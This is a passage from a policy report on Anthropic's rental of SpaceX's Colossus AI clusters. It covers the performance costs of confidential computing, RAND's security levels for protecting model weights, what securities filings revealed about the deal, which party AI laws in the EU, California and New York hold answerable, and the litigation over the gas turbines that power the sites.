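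Estimates of how much confidential computing slows a model vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100s produced 4–8% fewer tokens per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited 21–30% longer. On Blackwell chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found very small performance losses with carefully adjusted software, whereas Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found much larger ones.

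| Test | Chip | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference | 4–8% lower throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | One H100 | Inference | 21–30% longer waits |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, adjusted software | 1–3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, standard software | 30–40% lower throughput |
| Nvidia | B300 | Inference | 1–7.5% lower throughput |
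| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Inference | 13–27% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% longer steps, or 24% in one 8-bit test |

Both Blackwell studies attribute the slowdown to communication. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. But each command from the main processor passes through an encrypted channel, and Asad and Grunseid found that this adds about 12 microseconds per command. Their test program needed 181 commands to write one token for each of eight users, and it took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When they combined the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%.

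If Anthropic protected all the capacity it will rent from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month, a 3% loss of throughput would waste about $93 million a month, and a 27% loss would waste about $840 million.

Training slows down more because the chips exchange more data. The tests above used only one server, while a frontier run needs thousands. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode stops a GPU from exchanging data directly with the network card, so the data must go through the main processors on an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. At that rate, the 40 gigabytes per step in the earlier example of data-parallel training would take at least four seconds instead of 0.8. Developers can hide some of that delay by doing other work at the same time, and a newer standard for connecting chips should eventually let the data take the direct route. For now, confidential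 computing is far more practical for serving a model on rented Hopper or Blackwell machines than for training a large one.

### RAND's security levels

Developers and their critics need a way to state how much protection is enough. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues supplied the usual one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. They defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably withstand:

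- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by leading state-backed institutions.
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The scale measures a developer's whole system, so one good feature is not enough to reach a level. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 when it is available. The protected environment should resist physical attacks, generate and store the key to the weights itself, and run only audited and signed code. For dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest isolating the weights as soon as training starts, so that even the developer's staff cannot read them directly.

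By that standard, switching on the feature in today's GPUs would not be enough at a rented site, because Nvidia's guarantee excludes sophisticated physical attacks and the landlord's staff have the easiest physical access. Guards, cameras and rules about who may open a server would have to protect against those attacks, and the landlord normally controls these measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has begun to turn RAND's top level into specific requirements for AI data centres.

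### What Anthropic has promised about rented sites

Anthropic activated the third level of protections on its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists preventing the theft of model weights as one of the protections' two aims.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. In Habryka's reading, Anthropic had committed to resist corporate espionage teams, including any at the companies that host Claude's weights, and Habryka doubted that it could. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and has made no exceptions. Clinton added that he could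 not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka then asked whether Google, Microsoft or Amazon could still extract the weights if their own senior executives approved it. Clinton's statement does not settle this, because a developer can apply the same rules everywhere and still depend on a supplier's honesty. The answer probably varies by supplier. Amazon has a design that an outside firm has checked, while the TPUs that Anthropic uses at Google apparently had no built-in protection as recently as this spring. elsiejang1 writes that a developer is only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre it uses. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are neoclouds, which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned in September "have limited cybersecurity" (quoted in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026).

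Anthropic restructured its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July version separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic may redact the reports it publishes, but the policy provides for external review, so an outside reviewer could assess the protections at a rented site even if Anthropic does not want to describe them in public. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, so a customer worried about a particular data centre would do better to rely on a contract.

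### What is public about security at Colossus

Anthropic owns its models and data under the SpaceX agreements. This ownership would help it in court after a theft, but it does not make the models or data harder to steal.

In May 2026, Nvidia listed SpaceXAI among 11 cloud providers that "are adopting" its confidential computing. The list also includes Lambda, Microsoft and Nscale, which, like SpaceXAI, supply Anthropic. The announcement does not name Colossus or any customer. Nvidia's website gives one example of SpaceXAI using the technology, a project with the computer maker Dell in which SpaceXAI protects its own model's weights on servers at other companies' premises. At Colossus the roles are reversed, since SpaceXAI is the operator and Anthropic has the model to protect.

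These statements do not establish whether Claude runs in confidential mode at either Colossus site, who administers the host systems or who holds the keys. The hardware may limit Anthropic's use of confidential mode. Most of the chips at Colossus 1 are H100s and H200s, so whether Anthropic could use the eight-GPU mode there may depend on how SpaceX cools the servers. The GB200s at both sites normally come in the large racks that Super Protocol still lists as awaiting support. This evidence is not enough for anyone outside the two companies to place Colossus on RAND's scale.

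### Shielding a model from its landlord while letting others check

Strong protection makes it harder for a provider to check how a customer uses its machines, as some governance proposals would require. In confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs switch off the counters that record how busy each part of the chip is, and the remote management system receives only basic information on the GPU's health. If the customer runs the host system, any other readings come from the customer's own software, so Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which used the GPU's built-in sensors, would depend on data supplied by the customer.

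The conflict is smaller for large training runs. Billing records, site power meters and network switches still work, so an operator could probably notice such a run. But the operator would lose finer detail, such as how many operations the run performed, and would have more trouble telling reinforcement learning from ordinary service to customers.

Attestation can recover some of that detail, because the party that checks the reports does not have to own the weights. Nvidia's reference architecture already uses this for companies that want to run a developer's model in their own data centres. The developer keeps sole control of the weights and code, while the customer controls what data goes in, where answers go and what the system may log. Both can verify that the approved software is running. Apple is applying a similar idea to a rented site. Nvidia says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute,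 which handles requests too demanding for a phone, will use Nvidia's chips on Google Cloud machines, and that before a user's data leaves the device, the system can prove that nobody has tampered with it.

A regulator could take the customer's place in such a scheme. Suppose Anthropic and the regulator agreed on a small program that counts training operations and reports only the total for each model. Anthropic would run the program inside the protected environment, and the hardware would sign a report confirming that the program was the agreed version. The regulator would learn the totals without SpaceX learning anything new about Claude. Heim and colleagues have suggested using confidential computing for this kind of selective proof.

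The scheme has to cover every chip, since a report from one GPU contains no information about the others. The cluster's owner can help check this without seeing any of the work. If SpaceX's records showed 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 and the regulator received valid reports from only 180,000, it could ask what the other 50,000 were doing. The counting program would also have to be impossible to bypass, which is difficult when engineers change the training code around it every day. Approving each new version of that code would slow research badly. It would be quicker for the regulator to approve only the counting program, but it would then need good evidence that no training could run without being counted.

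## What outsiders can learn about who uses which cluster

Researchers, journalists and investors depend on what companies publish, what they can see from outside a site, and what insiders tell the press. They cannot require SpaceX to hand over its network records or put a meter on the power line into Colossus 1, as a regulator could. Public visibility means how much these outsiders can establish about where a cluster is, how large it is, who uses it and for what.

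Outsiders can fairly easily find the location and size of a big site. Identifying its user is harder, because a change of user leaves almost no physical trace. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May 2026, the buildings, cooling towers and power lines stayed the same, so nobody could have identified the new tenant from a satellite image.

| Source | Where | How large | Who uses it | What for |
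|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcements | Usually | Often, in whichever unit the company prefers | If the companies want publicity | In general terms |
| Securities filings | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, often without a name | Rarely |
| Satellite images | Yes | An estimate from the cooling equipment | No | No |
| Power and air permits | Yes | The power supply, if it needs a permit | Usually only the operator of the site or power plant | No |
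| Press leaks | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Each source has gaps, even on the questions it suits best. Anyone adding up permits in Memphis would have missed the gas turbines that xAI treated as temporary. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus from June 2026, claims the first gigawatt-scale training cluster but puts the two Colossus sites at about one gigawatt combined. Since Colossus 1 accounts for more than 300 megawatts, Colossus II would have had roughly 700.

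Leaks have provided most evidence on how intensively companies use their chips, including reports that xAI left more than half of Colossus idle. But leaks come irregularly, and outsiders can rarely check them. For instance, the unconfirmed report that Anthropic's contract would end in mid-2027 came from a single account on X, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

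### How the price and exit terms became public

Anthropic and SpaceX did not disclose the terms of their deal when Anthropic announced it on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), published the same day. SpaceX disclosed the price and the right to cancel in its prospectus two weeks later. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider what the company pays each month, but only after the prospectus came out.

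SpaceX had to publish a prospectus because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Earlier in the year it was private and filed no public accounts, so PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) estimated its finances from outside. It put 2025 revenue at nearly $16 billion, close to the $15.5 billion that SpaceX later reported for its rockets and Starlink. Analysts can estimate a company's total revenue this way, but they could not have worked out the terms of SpaceX's contract with Anthropic.

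According to the first public prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. It mentioned no minimum period. On 28 May, Musk described a 180-day lease. SpaceX filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 1 June, and Stocktwits reports that it added an initial three-month period before either side could give notice. Together with the 90 days' notice, that made the minimum term about 180 days, matching Musk's description.

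Barchart argued before the amendment that investors would wrongly expect a contract lasting several years. That is only partly fair, because the first version disclosed the 90-day exit and so implied an even shorter commitment than the real one. But SpaceX also stated that payments would run through May 2029, and many reports multiplied the monthly price by the full term to get about $45 billion. Cape Fear Advisors complains in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the filing told investors the contract was long while Musk's posts told them it was short. The amendment settled the minimum term, but nobody outside the companies could tell how long they expected the deal to last.

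SpaceX added and removed other facts between drafts. The June amendment added a chip count of about 325,000 to the passage on Anthropic, which had none in the first public version. An earlier, confidential draft gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus II, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The public version says only that construction costs were considerably lower than industry benchmarks.

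Morningstar used the deleted figure of $2.7 million per megawatt to calculate that Anthropic's payments would cover the cost of SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month. The figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. It implies a cost of about $650 million for the 239-megawatt first cluster, while Epoch AI estimates $9.1 billion with the hardware included. A published description of what the figure covered would have prevented the error.

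### Why SpaceX did not file the contracts

A prospectus summarises a company's contracts, but US securities law sometimes requires the company to file the contracts themselves. Item 601 of Regulation S-K (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 229.601*, 2023) sets out when this is required. Regulation S-K covers what companies must disclose to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

A company must file any important contract made outside the ordinary course of its business. If a contract is of a kind that normally goes with the business, the company need not file it unless it belongs to one of four categories:

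- contracts with insiders, such as directors, officers or certain shareholders;
- contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent", such as one to sell the major part of its products or services;
- purchases or sales of property or equipment worth more than 15% of the company's fixed assets;
- important leases under which the company holds property described in the filing.

The day after Musk's post, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied through its lawyers on 1 June that the agreements were ordinary-course contracts outside all four categories. In the reply, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX said its business was not substantially dependent on them because chips were so scarce that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. It also said that either company could leave on 90 days'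 notice, which it called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

The argument about scarcity had good support, because Google signed its own contract with SpaceX four days later. The argument from the exit clause is weaker. A right to cancel meant SpaceX could not count on the contract's revenue, but it did not reduce what SpaceX would lose if Anthropic left.

The June contracts were worth $15 billion a year, equal to 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Added to that revenue, they would have made up about 45% of the total. If "major part" means more than half, Anthropic fell just short of the rule's example. But the example does not set a minimum, so SpaceX's position was defensible but not obviously right.

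The public could not examine this reasoning when SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. The SEC keeps its correspondence about a share offering confidential for at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect (McKenna and Usvyatsky, *Post-mortem*, 2026). It released the SpaceX letters on 13 July, 31 days after the listing.

Filed copies of the contracts could have settled several open questions, such as whether SpaceX may suspend service under acceptable-use rules, whether it may analyse Anthropic's network traffic, and who administers the servers. The copies might still have had gaps, because Item 601 lets a company black out terms that it keeps confidential and that are not material (important to investors). The SEC's staff can demand the full text, but the public cannot.

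### Customer B

After the listing, SpaceX stopped naming Anthropic in its filings. In its August report, it described only cloud customers in general, who could give notice after an initial period of "a number of months". That fits both the three months disclosed in June and the longer periods agreed later. Companies also file current reports when certain important events occur. SpaceX filed ten between the prospectus and the end of October, and only one announced a major agreement, which concerned its merger with Cursor.

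In its third-quarter report, published on 22 October, SpaceX identified the source of 34.5% of its revenue only as "Customer B". US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer supplies at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer. A week later, a source who asked for anonymity because the details were confidential told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026).

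Bloomberg was very probably right that Customer B is Anthropic. Infobae reports that Customer B pays SpaceX's AI division, and the customer's payments averaged about $1.68 billion a month. Anthropic was the only known customer of that division whose payments could have been that large, because Google's full payments did not begin until October and Reflection AI pays far less. The other customer above 10%, "Customer A" at 16.6%, may be the US government agencies that buy launches and satellite services.

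This kind of deduction works only when there are few candidates. In late 2024 Nvidia reported that three unnamed customers had each accounted for 12% of a quarter's revenue, according to Quartz's *3 Nvidia customers have each spent $10 billion on chips this year*. Because the shares were equal and Nvidia had many large buyers, outsiders could only guess which companies these were.

Outsiders sometimes credit a large fleet of chips to the wrong developer. When the chip company Broadcom announced a $10 billion order from an unnamed customer in September 2025, analysts speculated that it was OpenAI. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom’s $10B Mystery Customer Underscores Ballooning AI Investments* reports that Broadcom's president ruled that out a month later. The company named Anthropic as the buyer that December.

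### What Anthropic's own filing added

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June, the same day SpaceX sent its letter to the SEC, and published a prospectus on 26 October. Between those dates, the only new figure for its SpaceX contracts was the maximum that Reuters found in the confidential version.

The public prospectus showed that the companies had since agreed on higher payments and later exit dates. SpaceX had not published these changes under Anthropic's name when they were made. In June, one of SpaceX's reasons for not filing the agreements was that either company could soon exit. The later exit dates weaken that reason, but whether SpaceX reconsidered its position is not public.

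Anthropic also withheld the total of its computing and infrastructure commitments, redacting it from the October prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. MarketWatch estimated that the arrangements could involve up to $807 billion. Reuters had reported at least $518 billion in September, based on the earlier draft. Two weeks after the October prospectus, an amended version gave the total as $900.9 billion. The three figures have different dates and definitions, so they can't be used to judge either news organisation's accuracy, but they show how widely informed estimates can differ before a company publishes its own total.

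### What rules for investors leave out

The public record on this deal is unusually detailed because both companies sold shares to the public within six months. If both had stayed private, outsiders might have had only Anthropic's announcement and whatever reporters could obtain. A private developer and a private neocloud can sign an equally large contract without publishing anything.

Public companies have to disclose what matters to investors, which is not always what matters for overseeing AI. McKenna and Usvyatsky found that the SEC examined SpaceX's offering closely, sending 56 comments in its first letter, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of share offerings. But the changes they trace to the review concern matters such as user numbers, shareholders' rights, tax and the useful life of equipment.

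A large training run can also be too cheap to appear in a landlord's accounts. Suppose another customer had rented 220,000 H100s from SpaceX for 15 days in the third quarter, at the $5.30 per GPU-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay in June:

220,000 chips × 360 hours × $5.30 ≈ $420 million

Under the earlier assumptions, that would be enough to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in Executive Order 14110. The payment would equal 2.9% of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter, so SpaceX would not have had to list the customer, even with a letter in place of its name.

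The rules also do not require a company to disclose what it trains. SpaceX volunteered in its prospectus that Grok 5 was being trained at Colossus II, which helped it present its AI business to investors, but it did not describe what Anthropic would run. Anthropic's investors may want to know how much the company spends on research and on serving customers, but they have little need to know which model ran in which building.

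### Errors from listing clusters by owner

Many lists of large clusters name only one company for each site, usually the owner or operator. This is a sensible way to count the world's chips, because each chip appears once, but it misleads readers who treat the list as a ranking of AI developers.

Listing clusters by owner would attribute all the capacity at the two Colossus sites to SpaceX, even though Anthropic could soon have more than twice as much of it as SpaceX keeps. Epoch AI's latest estimates put the sites' total at about 1.75 million H100-equivalents. By the estimates given earlier, Anthropic and Google contracted for about 794,000 of these in June. If Anthropic's October terms add 220,000 Blackwell chips, the lower of the two earlier estimates, Anthropic will receive about another 556,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX would then have about 400,000 left for Grok and its smaller customers,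 less than a quarter of the total.

Even the term "owner" is ambiguous, so two careful researchers could list different owners for the same chips. SpaceX advertises "full ownership of training infrastructure" in its prospectus, but Valor's financing companies hold title to some of SpaceX's chips.

Listing a shared site under its best-known tenant overstates that tenant's capacity and leaves out the other users. For example, attributing all of Colossus II to Anthropic would leave out Google and SpaceX. Adding a landlord's total to its tenants' totals counts the rented chips twice. To avoid both errors, researchers need to divide each site among its users and keep data on chip users separate from data on chip owners, as Epoch AI does in its published data.

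A list by user also goes out of date faster than a list by owner, so each entry needs a date. Data centres rarely change owners, but under the June terms Anthropic could have left both Colossus sites by early November.

### What a useful record would contain

A record can avoid these errors by listing the owner, operator and users separately and giving the source and date of each fact. The table shows what such a record for Colossus 1 could contain at the start of December 2026.

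| Item | Colossus 1 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Converted factory in South Memphis | Company statements and satellite images |
| Chips | About 230,000, or 276,000 H100-equivalents | Musk's statements and Epoch AI's calculation |
| IT power | About 340 megawatts | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Owner of the chips | SpaceX, as far as is known | SpaceX's prospectus |
| Operator | SpaceX | SpaceX's prospectus |
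| User | Anthropic, since May 2026 | Anthropic's announcement |
| Earliest end of the contract | April to June 2027; which agreement covers the site is unclear | Anthropic's prospectus |
| Declared use | Serving subscribers | Anthropic's statement in May |
| Division between training and inference | Not public | None |
| Largest training run | Not public | None |

Outsiders can fill in most of this entry only because Colossus 1 is one of the best-documented sites in the world and has a single tenant. An entry for Colossus II would also need each customer's share, which no published source gives.

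Publishing everything at once would help competitors and spies. The SEC's treatment of contracts is a partial model, in which the company publishes a redacted version and officials can demand the rest. A government could publish each site's owner, operator, main users and approximate size, perhaps after a few months, while companies reported exact chip counts and training totals in confidence. Someone would still have to check those reports, because filing them with a government doesn't make a developer's claims about its use of a cluster more reliable.

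## Which party the law holds answerable

A law on large AI models can bind the developer that trains a model, the company that holds the cluster, or the provider that rents out the machines. The AI laws now in force in the European Union and California bind developers. A 2023 US executive order also bound companies that held clusters, but President Trump revoked it. A 2024 California bill would have bound providers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. At Colossus 1, the laws in force therefore give Anthropic duties concerning Claude but give SpaceX none concerning Anthropic, its tenant.

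### Duties on the developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the lowest threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. On the assumptions used earlier, Colossus 1 could perform that many in a day and a half. The developer, which the Act calls a "provider", must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission may designate models trained with less compute as posing one.

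The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic has these duties for Claude because it sells the model in the EU, regardless of where it was trained. The duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

Some of the Act's duties are hard to meet at a rented site without the owner's help. Article 55 requires the developer to protect the model's "physical infrastructure" as well as the model. At Colossus that infrastructure belongs to SpaceX, so Anthropic relies on its contract to make SpaceX guard the building. The developer must also document the compute, time and energy used in training. SpaceX has the electricity meters, but the Act lets a developer estimate energy use from compute. The required documentation does not include where the training ran or who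 owned the chips.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, though National Law Review notes that some provisions start in 2027. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not specify whether the total includes the operations a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning, which can decide which side of the threshold the model falls on, as the earlier example showed. The EU Act's preamble is clearer, because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

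SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

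The statute bases its coverage of companies on compute, but does not require them to report how much they used. The report on a new model must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer must also include the results of risk assessments. California's lawmakers seem to have seen the lack of compute reporting as a weakness, because from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is above the threshold.

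A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a technician at Colossus copied Claude's weights and nobody was hurt, Anthropic would not have to report the theft as one. SpaceX, which is also a frontier developer, has to report incidents involving Grok but not incidents involving a tenant's model. It could report those voluntarily, because the state's reporting system is open to the public.

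New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so having Claude users in New York would be enough to bring Anthropic under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments brought the act close to California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, replaced a compute-based test for the largest developers with one based on revenue.

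New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that authority to ask developers where they train their models, which neither state's statute requires them to disclose.

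Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

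### Duties on the holder of a cluster

Under Executive Order 14110, holders of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The interim threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second applied only to machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that threshold took about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. The order did not specify a precision, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued either that it had to report or that it did not.

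A cluster at this threshold, running at 35% of its peak speed, would take 33 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the number at which the order required developers to report a training run. The government would therefore have had a list of the sites where a developer could train a reportable model in about a month. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring both developers and cluster holders to report every quarter, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the order.

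The federal government does not appear to have replaced the cluster report. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would again bind the developer, who would have to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

Europe does regulate data centre operators, though for other reasons. A 2024 EU regulation requires the owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each year on the centres' size, energy use and water use. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators of most data centres of one megawatt or more to secure them and report serious incidents. A company in SpaceX's position would have duties under one of these measures if its site were in the EU or Britain, but neither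 measure would require it to report which models its tenants trained.

### Duties on the provider

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have gone further. It would have imposed duties on anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, once a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. A covered model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

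The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

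These duties depended on what the customer could train with its compute, so the operator did not first have to find out whether the customer was training models or serving users. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 would have triggered the duties within about two weeks, even if Anthropic ran only inference there.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not discuss the duties on cluster operators at length. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped those duties.

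### What each rule would reveal about Colossus

The table applies each rule to Anthropic's use of Colossus, on the assumption that Anthropic trains a model there that exceeds the thresholds.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who would report | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Anthropic | That the model exceeds 10²⁵ operations; compute, training time and energy, if the Commission asks |
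| SB 53 | In force | Anthropic | How it manages catastrophic risks, and any critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Anthropic | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | SpaceX and Anthropic | From SpaceX, the site and its computing power; from Anthropic, the training run, its security and test results |
| SB 1047, provider duties | Vetoed | SpaceX, on request | Anthropic's identity, payment, stated purpose and record of access |

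No law in force requires anyone to tell a government that Anthropic rents Colossus, how many chips it has there or which models it trains on them. The European Commission could learn a model's total compute from Anthropic, but would have no record from SpaceX to compare that number with.

Reviving the order and the bill would fill some of these gaps. A government would then learn from SpaceX that the cluster existed and who was using it, and from Anthropic that a large training run was under way. It still would not get regular reports on how Anthropic divided the site between training and inference.

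SB 1047 would also have worked less well at sites that a developer runs itself. At a site in the Anthropic Direct programme, the "operator" might be Fluidstack or Anthropic. If the operator were Anthropic, it would have had no customer to check.

### Whether to bind developers alone

The first argument for binding only developers is that they are better able to find out what their models can do. SB 53 addresses models that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic can test Claude for such abilities, but SpaceX can't assess them from its power meters and network switches. It is also easier to hold one company to account than several suppliers that could blame one another for an omission.

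Duties on providers would apply to neoclouds that develop no models. They would also give a company like SpaceX a legal reason to monitor a competitor that rents its computing clusters.

The argument for binding owners or providers as well is that developers might not report everything. A developer that wants to avoid SB 53 can stay silent, and California has no list of large clusters or their customers to check against. Under Executive Order 14110, the federal government would have learned where the large clusters were.

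Some duties also suit the operator better because it controls the building. The EU Act makes Anthropic responsible for the physical security of machines that SpaceX owns. Their protection therefore depends on Anthropic's bargaining power with SpaceX, which will soon be able to end the contracts on 90 days' notice. Placing the duty directly on SpaceX would remove that dependence. The operator is also the only company that can reliably stop a computation if the developer refuses or has lost control of its model, although SB 1047 would have provided only for a full shutdown.

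Much of this disagreement depends on which developers lawmakers are worried about. If they expect the danger to come from a few well-known developers that report honestly, duties on providers add cost and little information, but if they worry about false reports or unknown developers, they need a second source of information. The provider's duties can be small in either case. SpaceX, for example, could report its site, capacity and main customers without judging whether Claude is safe.

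### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Under the US Clean Air Act, the owner or operator of a major new source of air pollution needs a permit before building it, but a company that merely uses what the source produces does not.

At Colossus 1, xAI ran up to 35 gas turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said lacked permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI Data Centre*. A letter of objection from the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (2025) shows that the permit applicant was CTC Property LLC. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one, the Tri-State Defender reports. Anthropic took over the site's computing capacity five months later, but SpaceX still runs the site.

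The larger dispute concerns a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies Colossus II across the state line. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 14 April, accuses xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech of installing 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. MZX Tech owns the land and the plant. The NAACP sued it as owner and operator, and xAI as another operator.

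A subsidiary created to hold one property may have little money and few staff, so a duty on the owner alone might not reach the people making the decisions. Suing both companies avoids this problem, which also affects AI clusters. A rule on clusters that used the words "owner or operator" would cover both SpaceX and the Valor companies that hold title to some of its chips.

Whether a plant needs a permit depends on how much it could emit. The complaint relies on a threshold of 250 tons a year of any regulated pollutant and estimates that the 27 turbines could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A regulator can apply this test before anyone measures the actual pollution or finds out who uses the electricity. The old threshold for clusters was similar, since it depended on how fast the machines could calculate. SB 53's threshold instead depends on how many operations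 a developer actually used, which is harder for an outsider to check.

Mississippi's regulators decided that the turbines needed no permit because they were on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The plant then grew quickly. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* used the company's correspondence with the state to identify 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus II, at least 57 of them in Mississippi. By July the state had counted 69 at Southaven, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. That month the company said removing them all would take a year, according to Campbell's (2026) *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*.

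The Department of Justice sided with the company and, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asked to join the suit as a plaintiff so that it could have the case dismissed. It argued that the data centre was important to national security, and a Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join but refused to let it end the case. She wrote that Congress had meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments declined to enforce the Clean Air Act (quoted in Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

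On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she found the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, which removed one of the company's main defences. The court has not decided whether xAI broke the law. At the time of that report, the court had also not ruled on the NAACP's request for an order stopping the turbines during the case. In the latest known step, the government asked the court on 30 November for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

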